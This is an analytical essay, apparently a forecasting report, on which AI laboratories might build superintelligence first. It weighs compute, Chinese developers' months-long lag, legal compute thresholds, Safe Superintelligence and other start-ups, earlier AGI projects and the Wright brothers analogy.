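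Opinions of Meta's and xAI's models have been fairly consistently unfavourable. FutureSearch called Meta's Llama 4 "a bust" and xAI's Grok 4 and 4.1 "underwhelming". Those models are old now, so a more recent judgement deserves more weight. In late November, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, still described the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Neither Meta nor xAI was left out for lack of ambition. Gul grouped xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as the American laboratories founded to build models, and Meta spent heavily on recruiting in 2025.

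SpaceX's intentions are harder to infer, because it rents so much of its computing power to Anthropic. You (May 2026) put the rent at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. A company confident of overtaking Anthropic with those chips would probably have kept them. But SpaceX was also expanding its second Colossus site, and the rent could help pay for that.

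FutureSearch's forecast is a useful check on how much compute matters. It ranked five laboratories from first to fifth on each of five inputs:

| Laboratory | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | Automation of research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
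| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average, but FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and research automation and picked Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026. Artificial Analysis's November ranking matches that pick. Anthropic was last in the compute column and xAI second, but that isn't enough to conclude that compute hardly matters.

That would go too far, because FutureSearch marked Anthropic and OpenAI down for using other companies' chips. Epoch's estimates of the compute each laboratory *used* put OpenAI first, Anthropic third and SpaceXAI fifth. By that measure, the three companies with the best models also used the most compute, although the estimates for Anthropic and Meta overlap. Meta remains the main exception, with plenty of chips but no leading model.

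Meta and SpaceXAI are credible builders in that they intend to build superintelligence and spend heavily on training large models. They have not yet shown that they can train models as well as the leaders do.

### How far behind the Chinese developers are

China has many more companies training competitive models. Gul names more than a dozen, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. The list also includes DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund; Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University; and Meituan, which is best known for delivering food.

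Testers usually measure how far a developer is behind American companies by finding the older American model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two release dates. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which is a lag of six months.

That comparison comes from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), made similar estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* contains several more. Most of these estimates concern open-weight models, but the best open-weight models have lately been Chinese.

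| Models | What the test measured | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Several fields combined | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch's general index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Several fields combined | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking and other cyber skills | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
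| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3 (October 2026) | Hacking and other cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Four to eight months is a fair summary of the estimates of the American lead. The US government has an obvious interest in such a lead, but the British and independent estimates are in the same range as its own.

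Some of the spread comes from the choice of test. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 nearly matched the best American models on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 91.4% against 92.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

The difference probably has two causes. Every good model now scores above 90% on GPQA Diamond, so the test can no longer separate them. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train on it, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

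Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and how it compared with leading American models depended almost entirely on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that people see. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking.

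In one hacking test, models tried to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run code of their choice on an average of 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3 never did. In another test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The American leaders averaged 28.5 steps, Kimi K3 17 and GLM-5.2 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so on this test it lags as much in reliability as in how far it can get.

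Some estimates give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% in June, down from 9% in May. These percentages can't be converted into months. They also tend to shrink as all developers near the maximum score on a test, whether or not the weaker developer is catching up.

The trend is unclear too. UK AISI measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its mid-2026 figure was lower. But it warned that Chinese models might not match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch's October estimate was at the upper end of UK AISI's range. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month lag in late November.

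### Following and leading

A developer that is six months behind has shown that it can train a model as good as the world's best of six months ago. Only a handful of organisations can do that. Whether such a developer could reach superintelligence first depends partly on how it has kept up.

One explanation is distillation, or training on the answers of another company's model. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder argued that Kimi K3's weak hacking results were consistent with the accusation. A distilled model should do best on the kinds of tasks its maker copied most, and worse on others.

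Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* rejects copying from American models as the explanation for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The model beat Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests of programming by AI agents, with about 750 billion parameters, a third as many as Kimi K3. Copying alone can't easily explain how it did better than the models it would have copied. But it could have learned a lot from American models and improved on that with Z.ai's own methods. The public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

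Chips are a more certain limit. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI read more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, and found that they still relied on Nvidia chips while exploring Chinese alternatives.

Chinese alternatives to the restricted chips have improved. Meituan says that it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese processors. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) said this would have been "inconceivable" when the export controls began. LongCat 2.0 shows that Chinese chips can support one very large training run, but a frontier laboratory also needs chips for the experiments beforehand and for serving users afterwards.

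Income is the other limit, at least for the start-ups. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. Anthropic took in more than that every day in the third quarter of 2026.

Investors can make up some of the difference. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July. Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for AI from their other large businesses, so low AI revenue matters much less to them. Alibaba also passes the test of intention, because its chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to "artificial superintelligence" in September 2025.

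The popularity of Chinese models is poor evidence that their developers have caught up. Fortune reported that in mid-July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among many companies' models, were all Chinese. Price was a large part of the reason. UK AISI calculated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenRouter's figures also exclude sales that Anthropic and OpenAI make directly to large customers.

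Gul sees China's many developers as a strength, because the country would stay near the frontier even if one or two of them failed. That is a good argument about national competitiveness, but any single Chinese company's prospects are less encouraging because the developers share a limited supply of advanced chips. If superintelligence takes one enormous effort, a country with 20 good laboratories could be worse placed than a country with three that each have several times the compute. A merger or a government order could change that quickly.

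### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Microsoft and Amazon are the hardest companies to classify, because little is public about the scale of their own frontier work. Gul lists Amazon among the technology giants that have put resources into their own models. The US government seems to regard Microsoft as a developer too. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May to let officials test their most advanced models before release.

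Microsoft and Amazon both sell access to Claude, a leading model that neither of them built, through their cloud services, so strong AI sales at either company are not evidence that it has a strong model of its own. Both could afford a serious attempt to build one, and they may be making one. Each is a potential builder until it releases a model that competes with the leaders in independent tests.

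Nvidia is mainly a supplier, but it also trains models. It has first access to its own chips and could in principle keep more of them. It is less likely to do so than that access suggests, because it would have to turn away some of its biggest customers and compete with the rest. For now, it belongs in the same group as Microsoft and Amazon.

### Governments

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a leading developer from selling its best models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). One of them, Claude Fable 5, had come out that month. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

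A government can stop a release with legal authority and a few officials, but training a frontier model takes a specialised team, which no government is publicly known to have. Even CAISI, which has some of the US government's best AI testers, evaluates models made by companies. For its July report, it downloaded Z.ai's model and ran it on cloud servers, and it used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services.

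The US government turns to companies for frontier AI. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a Department of Energy programme to use AI in science, for which the department made agreements with 24 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The department also asked for outside proposals on partnerships to develop "transformational" AI models.

A government could become a builder much faster by taking over a laboratory than by starting one, because it would get the chips and the models at once. But the researchers could resign and take much of the know-how with them. Only countries that have a frontier laboratory could try this, which for now means mainly the United States and China.

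### The accord and the lawsuit

Two lists from late 2026 name almost the same companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord of September. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The other list comes from opponents of the industry. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued "five of the world's leading" AI companies (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) also names the defendants. They are all the accord's signatories except Nvidia, and they are the same five companies whose compute Epoch estimates.

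The suit bears directly on the companies' intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint names five practices as unlawful, including developing AGI or superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. So the plaintiffs accuse all five companies of trying to build superintelligence, and quote the companies' own executives to show how dangerous it could be. No court has ruled on the claims.

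The agreement between the lists is reassuring but not very strong evidence, because the White House and the plaintiffs could both have started from the same news coverage, and neither tested any models. Neither had much reason to include Chinese developers, since the accord is between American companies and the US president, and the suit relies on Californian law. The lists are reasonable guides to the main American builders, but they don't show how those companies compare with Z.ai or Moonshot, or which of the five is ahead.

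### Why legal thresholds stop working

Lawmakers often set a threshold for training compute instead of naming companies. They measure compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

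These numbers sound enormous, but a rough calculation shows how many organisations could reach them. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. Suppose a training run achieves 40% of that:

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

That would take 10,000 H100s about a month. At $1.95 an hour per GPU, the rental price Epoch used for late 2024, it would cost about $14 million. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $135 million. Neither figure includes staff, data or earlier experiments, but many companies could afford them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had over a hundred times the computing capacity needed for the smaller run.

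Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and only two above 10²⁶. They expected much larger numbers by the end of 2028:

| Training compute | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
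| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning started with the total compute that the world would use for AI. They averaged two estimates of its growth, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year, giving the slower one three times the weight, and got about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of the total would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went into models at least a tenth the size of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. They also assumed that the largest model of each year would use between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute. A smaller share leaves more compute for other large models, so more of them pass the threshold.

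The forecast may undercount models, especially those far below the frontier, because its database includes only notable ones. It may also overstate how many models the law covers, because it includes some that their developers never offer in Europe or the United States. It also counts models rather than companies, and one company may release several a year, so a hundred models above 10²⁵ FLOP could come from 30 companies.

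The main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Kumar and Manning cite growth of 4 to 5 times a year in the compute used to train individual frontier models. At that rate, the largest training run becomes ten times bigger in about a year and a half. A fixed compute threshold that once covered two models soon covers dozens, including many from companies far behind the frontier.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run would avoid this. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. To know how big the largest run was, regulators would have to require companies to report it, because Epoch's data on closed frontier models has been limited since early 2025.

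California adds a second test, applying its strictest rules only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares small companies the paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to capability. Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million would have put it well below the threshold a few months before it released what was probably the world's best open-weight model.

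## Could a small or new laboratory get there first?

A small or new laboratory could build superintelligence first, but probably only by finding a method that needs far less compute than today's. If superintelligence takes as much compute as the leading companies are now buying, those companies could copy a newcomer's idea and run it at full scale before the newcomer had enough chips.

### Why scale favours the leaders

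The argument for the leading laboratories is that better AI takes more compute, which a newcomer would need years and tens of billions of dollars to get, and that rivals would copy the newcomer's ideas before then.

There is good evidence that compute matters. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies with the best models also used the most compute. Its *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will take investments of hundreds of billions of dollars and 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when it was written. This is a projection of what companies will spend, and superintelligence may require more or less. Meta's weaker models show that compute isn't enough by itself, but the argument holds as long as compute is necessary.

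A better method doesn't obviously help the small laboratory either. If it gets twice as much out of each chip, everyone who uses it benefits, and the company with the most chips gains the most, as long as the method keeps working at larger scales, as the most successful ones so far have done.

The cost of a leading training system has risen very quickly. These are rough estimates from 2025:

| Year | Leading training system | Approximate cost |
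|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips | $5–7 billion |
| 2025 | 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips | $7–11 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 chips of the GB200 generation or its successor, drawing 1 gigawatt | $35–45 billion |

A one-gigawatt campus takes one to two years to build and fill with chips. A five-gigawatt campus would cost about $200 billion, including $140 billion for computing hardware. Few investors can pay for that, and those who can have mostly backed companies that already have good models.

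Renting can save the construction time, as it did for Anthropic at SpaceX's Colossus site, but a newcomer would have to find an owner with enough spare computing capacity and pay billions of dollars a year.

Reasoning models are the best-known example of fast copying. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI published few details and hid the raw reasoning from users.

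The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, a little over four months later. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, R1 scored 79.8% and the full version of o1 scored 79.2%. Google had shown a reasoning model in December, and Anthropic and xAI followed in February. These companies could add the new kind of training to models they already had, so they didn't have to abandon earlier work.

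Suppose a start-up reveals a better method and needs a gigawatt to make full use of it. If rivals take four months to copy the method and the start-up takes 12 to 24 months to get a gigawatt campus, only the rivals can run the method at full scale for 8 to 20 months.

R1 also complicates the argument, because DeepSeek was not one of the compute-rich companies. DeepSeek estimated that renting the computers for the final training run of R1's underlying model would cost only $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. So a laboratory with modest resources can catch up quickly once someone else has proved that an idea works. But DeepSeek has not yet taken the lead, and in 2026 it was still months behind the best American models.

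The premise about copying is the weakest. OpenAI's product showed rivals that the method worked, and they could study its output. A laboratory that released nothing would give them much less information. Its staff could still leave for a rival, and its investors and chip suppliers would know something, but four months is a poor estimate of how long it takes to copy a method that nobody outside the laboratory has seen.

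### A method that needs much less compute

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained in physics, argues in *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (2025) that the contest over data centres may be irrelevant. He expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered type of learning algorithm, similar to the one the human cortex uses, rather than from language models. He thinks it would need far less compute than today's leading models.

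Byrnes also guesses that once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. A team of 50 could do 30 person-years of work in about seven months. If the team kept quiet, rivals might dismiss the approach as a curiosity until it was too late to copy it.

The human brain is the main reason to take this seriously. Joe Carlsmith (2020), in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's learning up to the age of 30 would come to:

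10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A training run that used a tenth of the computation at which the European Union's extra regulation begins would cost about $1.4 million in chip rental at late-2024 prices. A thousand H100s could finish it in a month, if the learning could run several hundred times faster than it does in a human life.

The cost depends heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain does. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the cost would be about $135 million, which a well-funded start-up could still pay. At 10²¹, which Carlsmith thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed, it would be over a trillion dollars.

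The calculation also leaves out the work of finding the algorithm. Evolution shaped the brain's learning over hundreds of millions of years, and researchers would have to reach something comparable through experiments, most of which would fail. The first version that worked would probably waste a lot of compute. The brain is also evidence only about human-level intelligence, and going far beyond that level could take much more compute.

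A small team has succeeded with a better method before, and one of its members, Ilya Sutskever, is now trying to do so again. In 2012 he, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained AlexNet, an image-recognition program, on two graphics cards made for video games. In that year's main image-recognition contest, AlexNet's five best guesses left out the right label for 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Google bought the three researchers' company the next year.

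So a small team did get there first, and a large company owned the result within months. Similarly, a small laboratory could provide the idea for superintelligence and a large one the chips. But if Byrnes is right about the last stretch of development, the small laboratory might not need a larger company to buy it.

Progress in language models has made his view less likely since he published it. They haven't levelled off, and one helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which weakens the claim that only a new kind of algorithm can go much further. It doesn't weaken the claim that a more efficient algorithm exists, since people learn to drive or speak from a tiny fraction of the data that a language model needs. The disagreement is about whether a small laboratory will find that algorithm before present methods are good enough to build superintelligence, and before the large laboratories, which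 are also looking for it.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the most prominent attempt by a small, new laboratory to build superintelligence first. Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, after stepping down as OpenAI's chief scientist. It has about 50 employees and promises a single product, a safe superintelligence. It had released no model, product or paper by 25 November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*.

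Sutskever's reasons resemble Byrnes's. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarises a November 2025 interview in which he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought more data and compute would still bring progress, but not another leap like the last one, so AI was returning to an age of research. He thinks today's models generalise far worse than people do. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* quotes him as saying that SSI is working on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

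Published figures for SSI's fundraising disagree. *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) gives more than $7 billion. The individual rounds add up to about $8 billion: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. The $5 billion is uncertain because neither company has disclosed it and, according to Hemmadi's *Nvidia backs Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence with chips and money* (2026), it comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

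NVIDIA (2026) announced that its investment and new Vera Rubin chips would let SSI increase its compute "by an order of magnitude". SSI promised to do this within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). SSI hasn't disclosed how much compute it started with, so it's hard to judge how much a tenfold increase would give it.

SSI's funding is a better guide. At about $45 billion per gigawatt, $5 billion would buy roughly 0.11 gigawatts of data centre and chips, and the full $8 billion would buy 0.18. OpenAI already had over ten times as much at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. SSI could get more computing power for its money by renting, but the gap would still be very large.

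SSI would nonetheless have plenty of compute to try out a new method, and a shortage of chips won't stop the company if the method is as efficient as Sutskever hopes. At late-2024 rental prices, $5 billion would pay for about 37 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size that very few models had reached by early 2025.

Nvidia's investment is some evidence that SSI's research is good. Nvidia says it invested after "rare access" to SSI's work, which almost no other outsider has had. But it had other reasons to invest. Semafor describes the deal as Nvidia "paying for a customer", because much of the $5 billion will come back as chip purchases, and someone else will want the computer if SSI fails. The deal also drew SSI away from Google's chips, which it had mainly relied on. And Nvidia has invested in Thinking Machines and Ineffable Intelligence, two other start-ups with quite different plans, so its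 investment in SSI isn't a strong endorsement of SSI's particular plan.

In August 2026, SSI briefly seemed about to publish something. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in the company, said that SSI's first model would come out that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, then announced that he had access to what would be the year's most important model release, but he didn't name the model.

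Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that SSI had solved continual learning. Today's models stop updating their parameters when training ends, and they hold any new document they read only in temporary memory. SSI's model would supposedly update its parameters as it read. This might reduce the advantage of scale, because a model could learn a job while doing it, without a huge training run first.

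No model appeared, and the speculation remains unconfirmed. Even if it were true, continual learning might not favour small laboratories for long. A model that learns from use would learn more with more users, and the large companies already have the most.

FutureSearch put the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 at 38% in August and 3% by late November. It gives a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. Its median date for SSI having a frontier model has varied from early 2029, in an August analysis, to June 2030 and April 2031 in later forecasts. One reason these dates are so late is that SSI has to catch up with companies that are improving quickly.

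SSI's silence is weak evidence of failure, since the company said from the start that it wouldn't release products along the way. But SSI hasn't shown that it can train a frontier model, so it isn't yet a credible builder by the standard that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google meet. Sutskever's record makes it a more plausible candidate than most companies that have shown no results.

### Other start-ups

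Thinking Machines and Reflection AI have taken the opposite approach and released models that outsiders can test. The scores in the table are from Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests. In autumn 2026, a model needed a score of 54 to rank fifth on it. The dates and most of the other figures come from FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*.

| Start-up | Founded | Money raised | Compute | Score of first model | Median forecast for a frontier model |
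|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About $8 billion | Undisclosed | No model | April 2031 |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | About $4.6 billion | Rents from SpaceX for $150 million a month | 30 | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Over $2 billion | At least 1 gigawatt planned, starting in early 2027 | About 25 | January 2032 |

Thinking Machines shows how long the first steps take, even for experienced people. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it, and its first model, Inkling, came out in July 2026, Ghaffary (2026) reported, more than a year later. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and was the best American open-weight model at its release, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). It was still roughly 20 points behind the best models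 on the index. (It scored 41 at the time, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the scale, and the table gives the newer equivalent.)

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the start-up also used data generated by other companies' open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. That is a sensible way to catch up cheaply, but it is less useful for getting ahead, because those models were themselves behind the frontier. At the moment, Thinking Machines is concentrating more on letting customers adapt its models than on getting ahead.

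Thinking Machines' agreement with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems is the largest compute plan of any of these start-ups. A gigawatt costs about twenty times what the company is known to have raised, so the plan depends on future investors or on renting. FutureSearch expects 0.7 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2028, and says nearly everything depends on the Nvidia deal.

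Reflection has spent most of its money on people and rented chips. It grew from about 60 employees to about 230 in a year and released its first model, Beam 1.0, in October 2026. Either company can end Reflection's lease with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, which would leave Reflection without most of its compute.

Neither company's first model is much evidence of whether a *new* method could win, since both are trying to train broadly the same kind of model as the leaders, but with less money. Two other start-ups are closer to the case Byrnes describes. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience rather than human data. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs because he thinks language models won't lead to human-level AI. FutureSearch doesn't expect a frontier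 model from Ineffable until 2036 or from AMI until 2039, but its definition of a frontier model relies on public rankings or expert assessments of the kind designed for today's models. A radically different system might do poorly on them until quite late.

### What became of earlier AGI projects

Older surveys of AGI projects give some idea of how well anyone could have predicted the leaders. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, counted 45 projects in 2017. A second survey, by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum, counted 72 in 2020. The four largest were Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI.

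Two of those four now lead the field, or belong to a company that does. The other two were brain-simulation projects that have since closed. A sample of the projects on the 2017 list shows how varied the approaches were:

| Project | Approach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Neural networks and reinforcement learning | Google merged it with Google Brain in 2023, and it now makes Gemini |
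| OpenAI | Neural networks and reinforcement learning | Released ChatGPT in 2022 and is still among the leaders |
| Human Brain Project | Brain research and simulation, with EU funding | Ended in 2023, leaving a set of shared research tools |
| Blue Brain | Detailed simulation of rodent brains | Ended in 2024 |
| Vicarious | Brain-inspired AI for vision and robots | An Alphabet company bought it in 2022 |
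| Uber AI Labs | Machine learning research inside a taxi-app company | Uber closed it in 2020 |
| Cyc | Common-sense facts and rules written by hand since 1984 | Became a commercial product but never a frontier model |
| Soar | A theory of human thought turned into software | Continues as academic research |

A declared interest in AGI predicted almost nothing, because every project on the list had either declared one or taken an approach that could lead to AGI. The 2020 survey also identified a separate group that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little activity.

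Size was a better guide. Picking the four largest projects would have been right half the time, because they included DeepMind and OpenAI, while a random pick from all 72 had about a 3% chance of being one of those two. Also requiring that a project train large neural networks would have left only those two. But that requirement is obvious mainly in hindsight. In 2017 many serious researchers thought that neural networks would need to be combined with hand-written rules, or that copying the brain in detail was more likely to work.

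Even the best rule would have missed Anthropic, because former OpenAI employees didn't found it until 2021. Its first funding round raised $124 million, trivial by 2026 standards, and about five years later it had the top-ranked model. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all date from 2023. Even a careful list of existing projects was therefore a poor guide to who would be competing six years later.

Someone who tracked departures from the leading laboratories could have spotted Anthropic, but would also have picked Inflection, which a DeepMind co-founder started in 2022, and Adept, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, and Amazon hired Adept's founders a few months later. SSI and Thinking Machines were also started by people who left leading laboratories, which makes them worth watching but doesn't make them likely to build superintelligence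 first.

Anthropic is the best evidence that a newcomer can become a leading laboratory, but the conditions it started in may no longer exist. When it entered, the compute for a leading model cost millions of dollars, and the company grew as the price rose. A laboratory starting in 2026 has to raise tens of billions at once or find another method.

### Langley and the Wright brothers

People who expect a small team to win often point to the invention of the aeroplane. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department and more money from the Smithsonian. He had flown an unmanned, steam-powered model more than half a mile in 1896. His full-size machine fell into the Potomac River on both attempts, in October and December 1903. Nine days after the second failure, Orville and Wilbur Wright flew at Kitty Hawk, after spending about $1,000 of their own money.

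Langley had mostly scaled up a design that had worked at a small scale. He concentrated on power, and his engine produced about 52 horsepower to the Wrights' 12. The Wrights thought control was the harder problem. They practised on gliders, and when published figures for the lift of wings turned out to be unreliable, they built a small wind tunnel and tested some 200 wing shapes. This work taught them things about flying that Langley hadn't learned despite his funding.

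The comparison applies to AI if the leading companies are also wrong about what the hard problem is, as Sutskever and LeCun more or less say they are. In that case, the extra compute is like Langley's bigger engine, and a small laboratory working on the right problem could pass them.

In other ways AI is very different from early aviation. The Wrights could test a wing in minutes with a wooden box and a fan, but a new training method may work on a few chips and fail on thousands, so testing it can be expensive. Langley had no record of success with full-size aircraft, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been building larger models for years and have mostly got better ones.

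The story of the Wright brothers is popular partly because it is surprising. Many other inventors with little money also tried to fly and failed, and few people remember them. The Manhattan Project, which had enormous resources, built the first atomic bomb, and no small team came close. The Wright brothers' success shows that a rival with little money can sometimes win, but not how often that happens.

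The Wrights flew first in 1903 but lost their lead within a few years. Louis Blériot flew a French monoplane across the English Channel in 1909, and American pilots in the First World War fought mostly in French aircraft. If superintelligence developed as aviation did, a small laboratory that got there first would soon have larger competitors with better versions. But a superintelligence, unlike an aeroplane, might be able to improve itself, and then a lead of a few months could be enough to stay ahead.

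### When AI does the research

AI that does AI research could help either side, depending on what a small laboratory lacks. Suppose, as a very simple model, that research output depends equally on labour and compute:

research output ∝ √(labour × compute)

A start-up with a thirtieth of a leader's compute and a sixtieth of its staff would have √(1/60 × 1/30), or about 2.4%, of the leader's output. If AI agents did all the research and both companies could run the same agents, each company's labour would depend on how many agents its chips could run. The start-up would then have a thirtieth of the leader's labour as well as a thirtieth of its compute, which would narrow the gap slightly by raising its output to 3.3% of the leader's.

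The result reverses if the start-up's researchers are exceptional. Suppose its small team is worth half of the leader's research staff, as SSI's investors presumably hope. Before automation, its output is √(1/2 × 1/30), or about 13% of the leader's. Afterwards it falls to the same 3.3%, because agents have replaced the research talent that was its advantage. Automation therefore hurts laboratories that rely on a few brilliant researchers the most.

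The effect is probably worse for newcomers than this, because they won't have the same agents. A leading company can use its newest model internally before selling it, or without ever selling it, and its terms may forbid customers from using the model to build a competitor. Open-weight models avoid that problem but are four to eight months behind. If automation made research ten times faster, a six-month lag would put a newcomer as far behind as a five-year lag does now.

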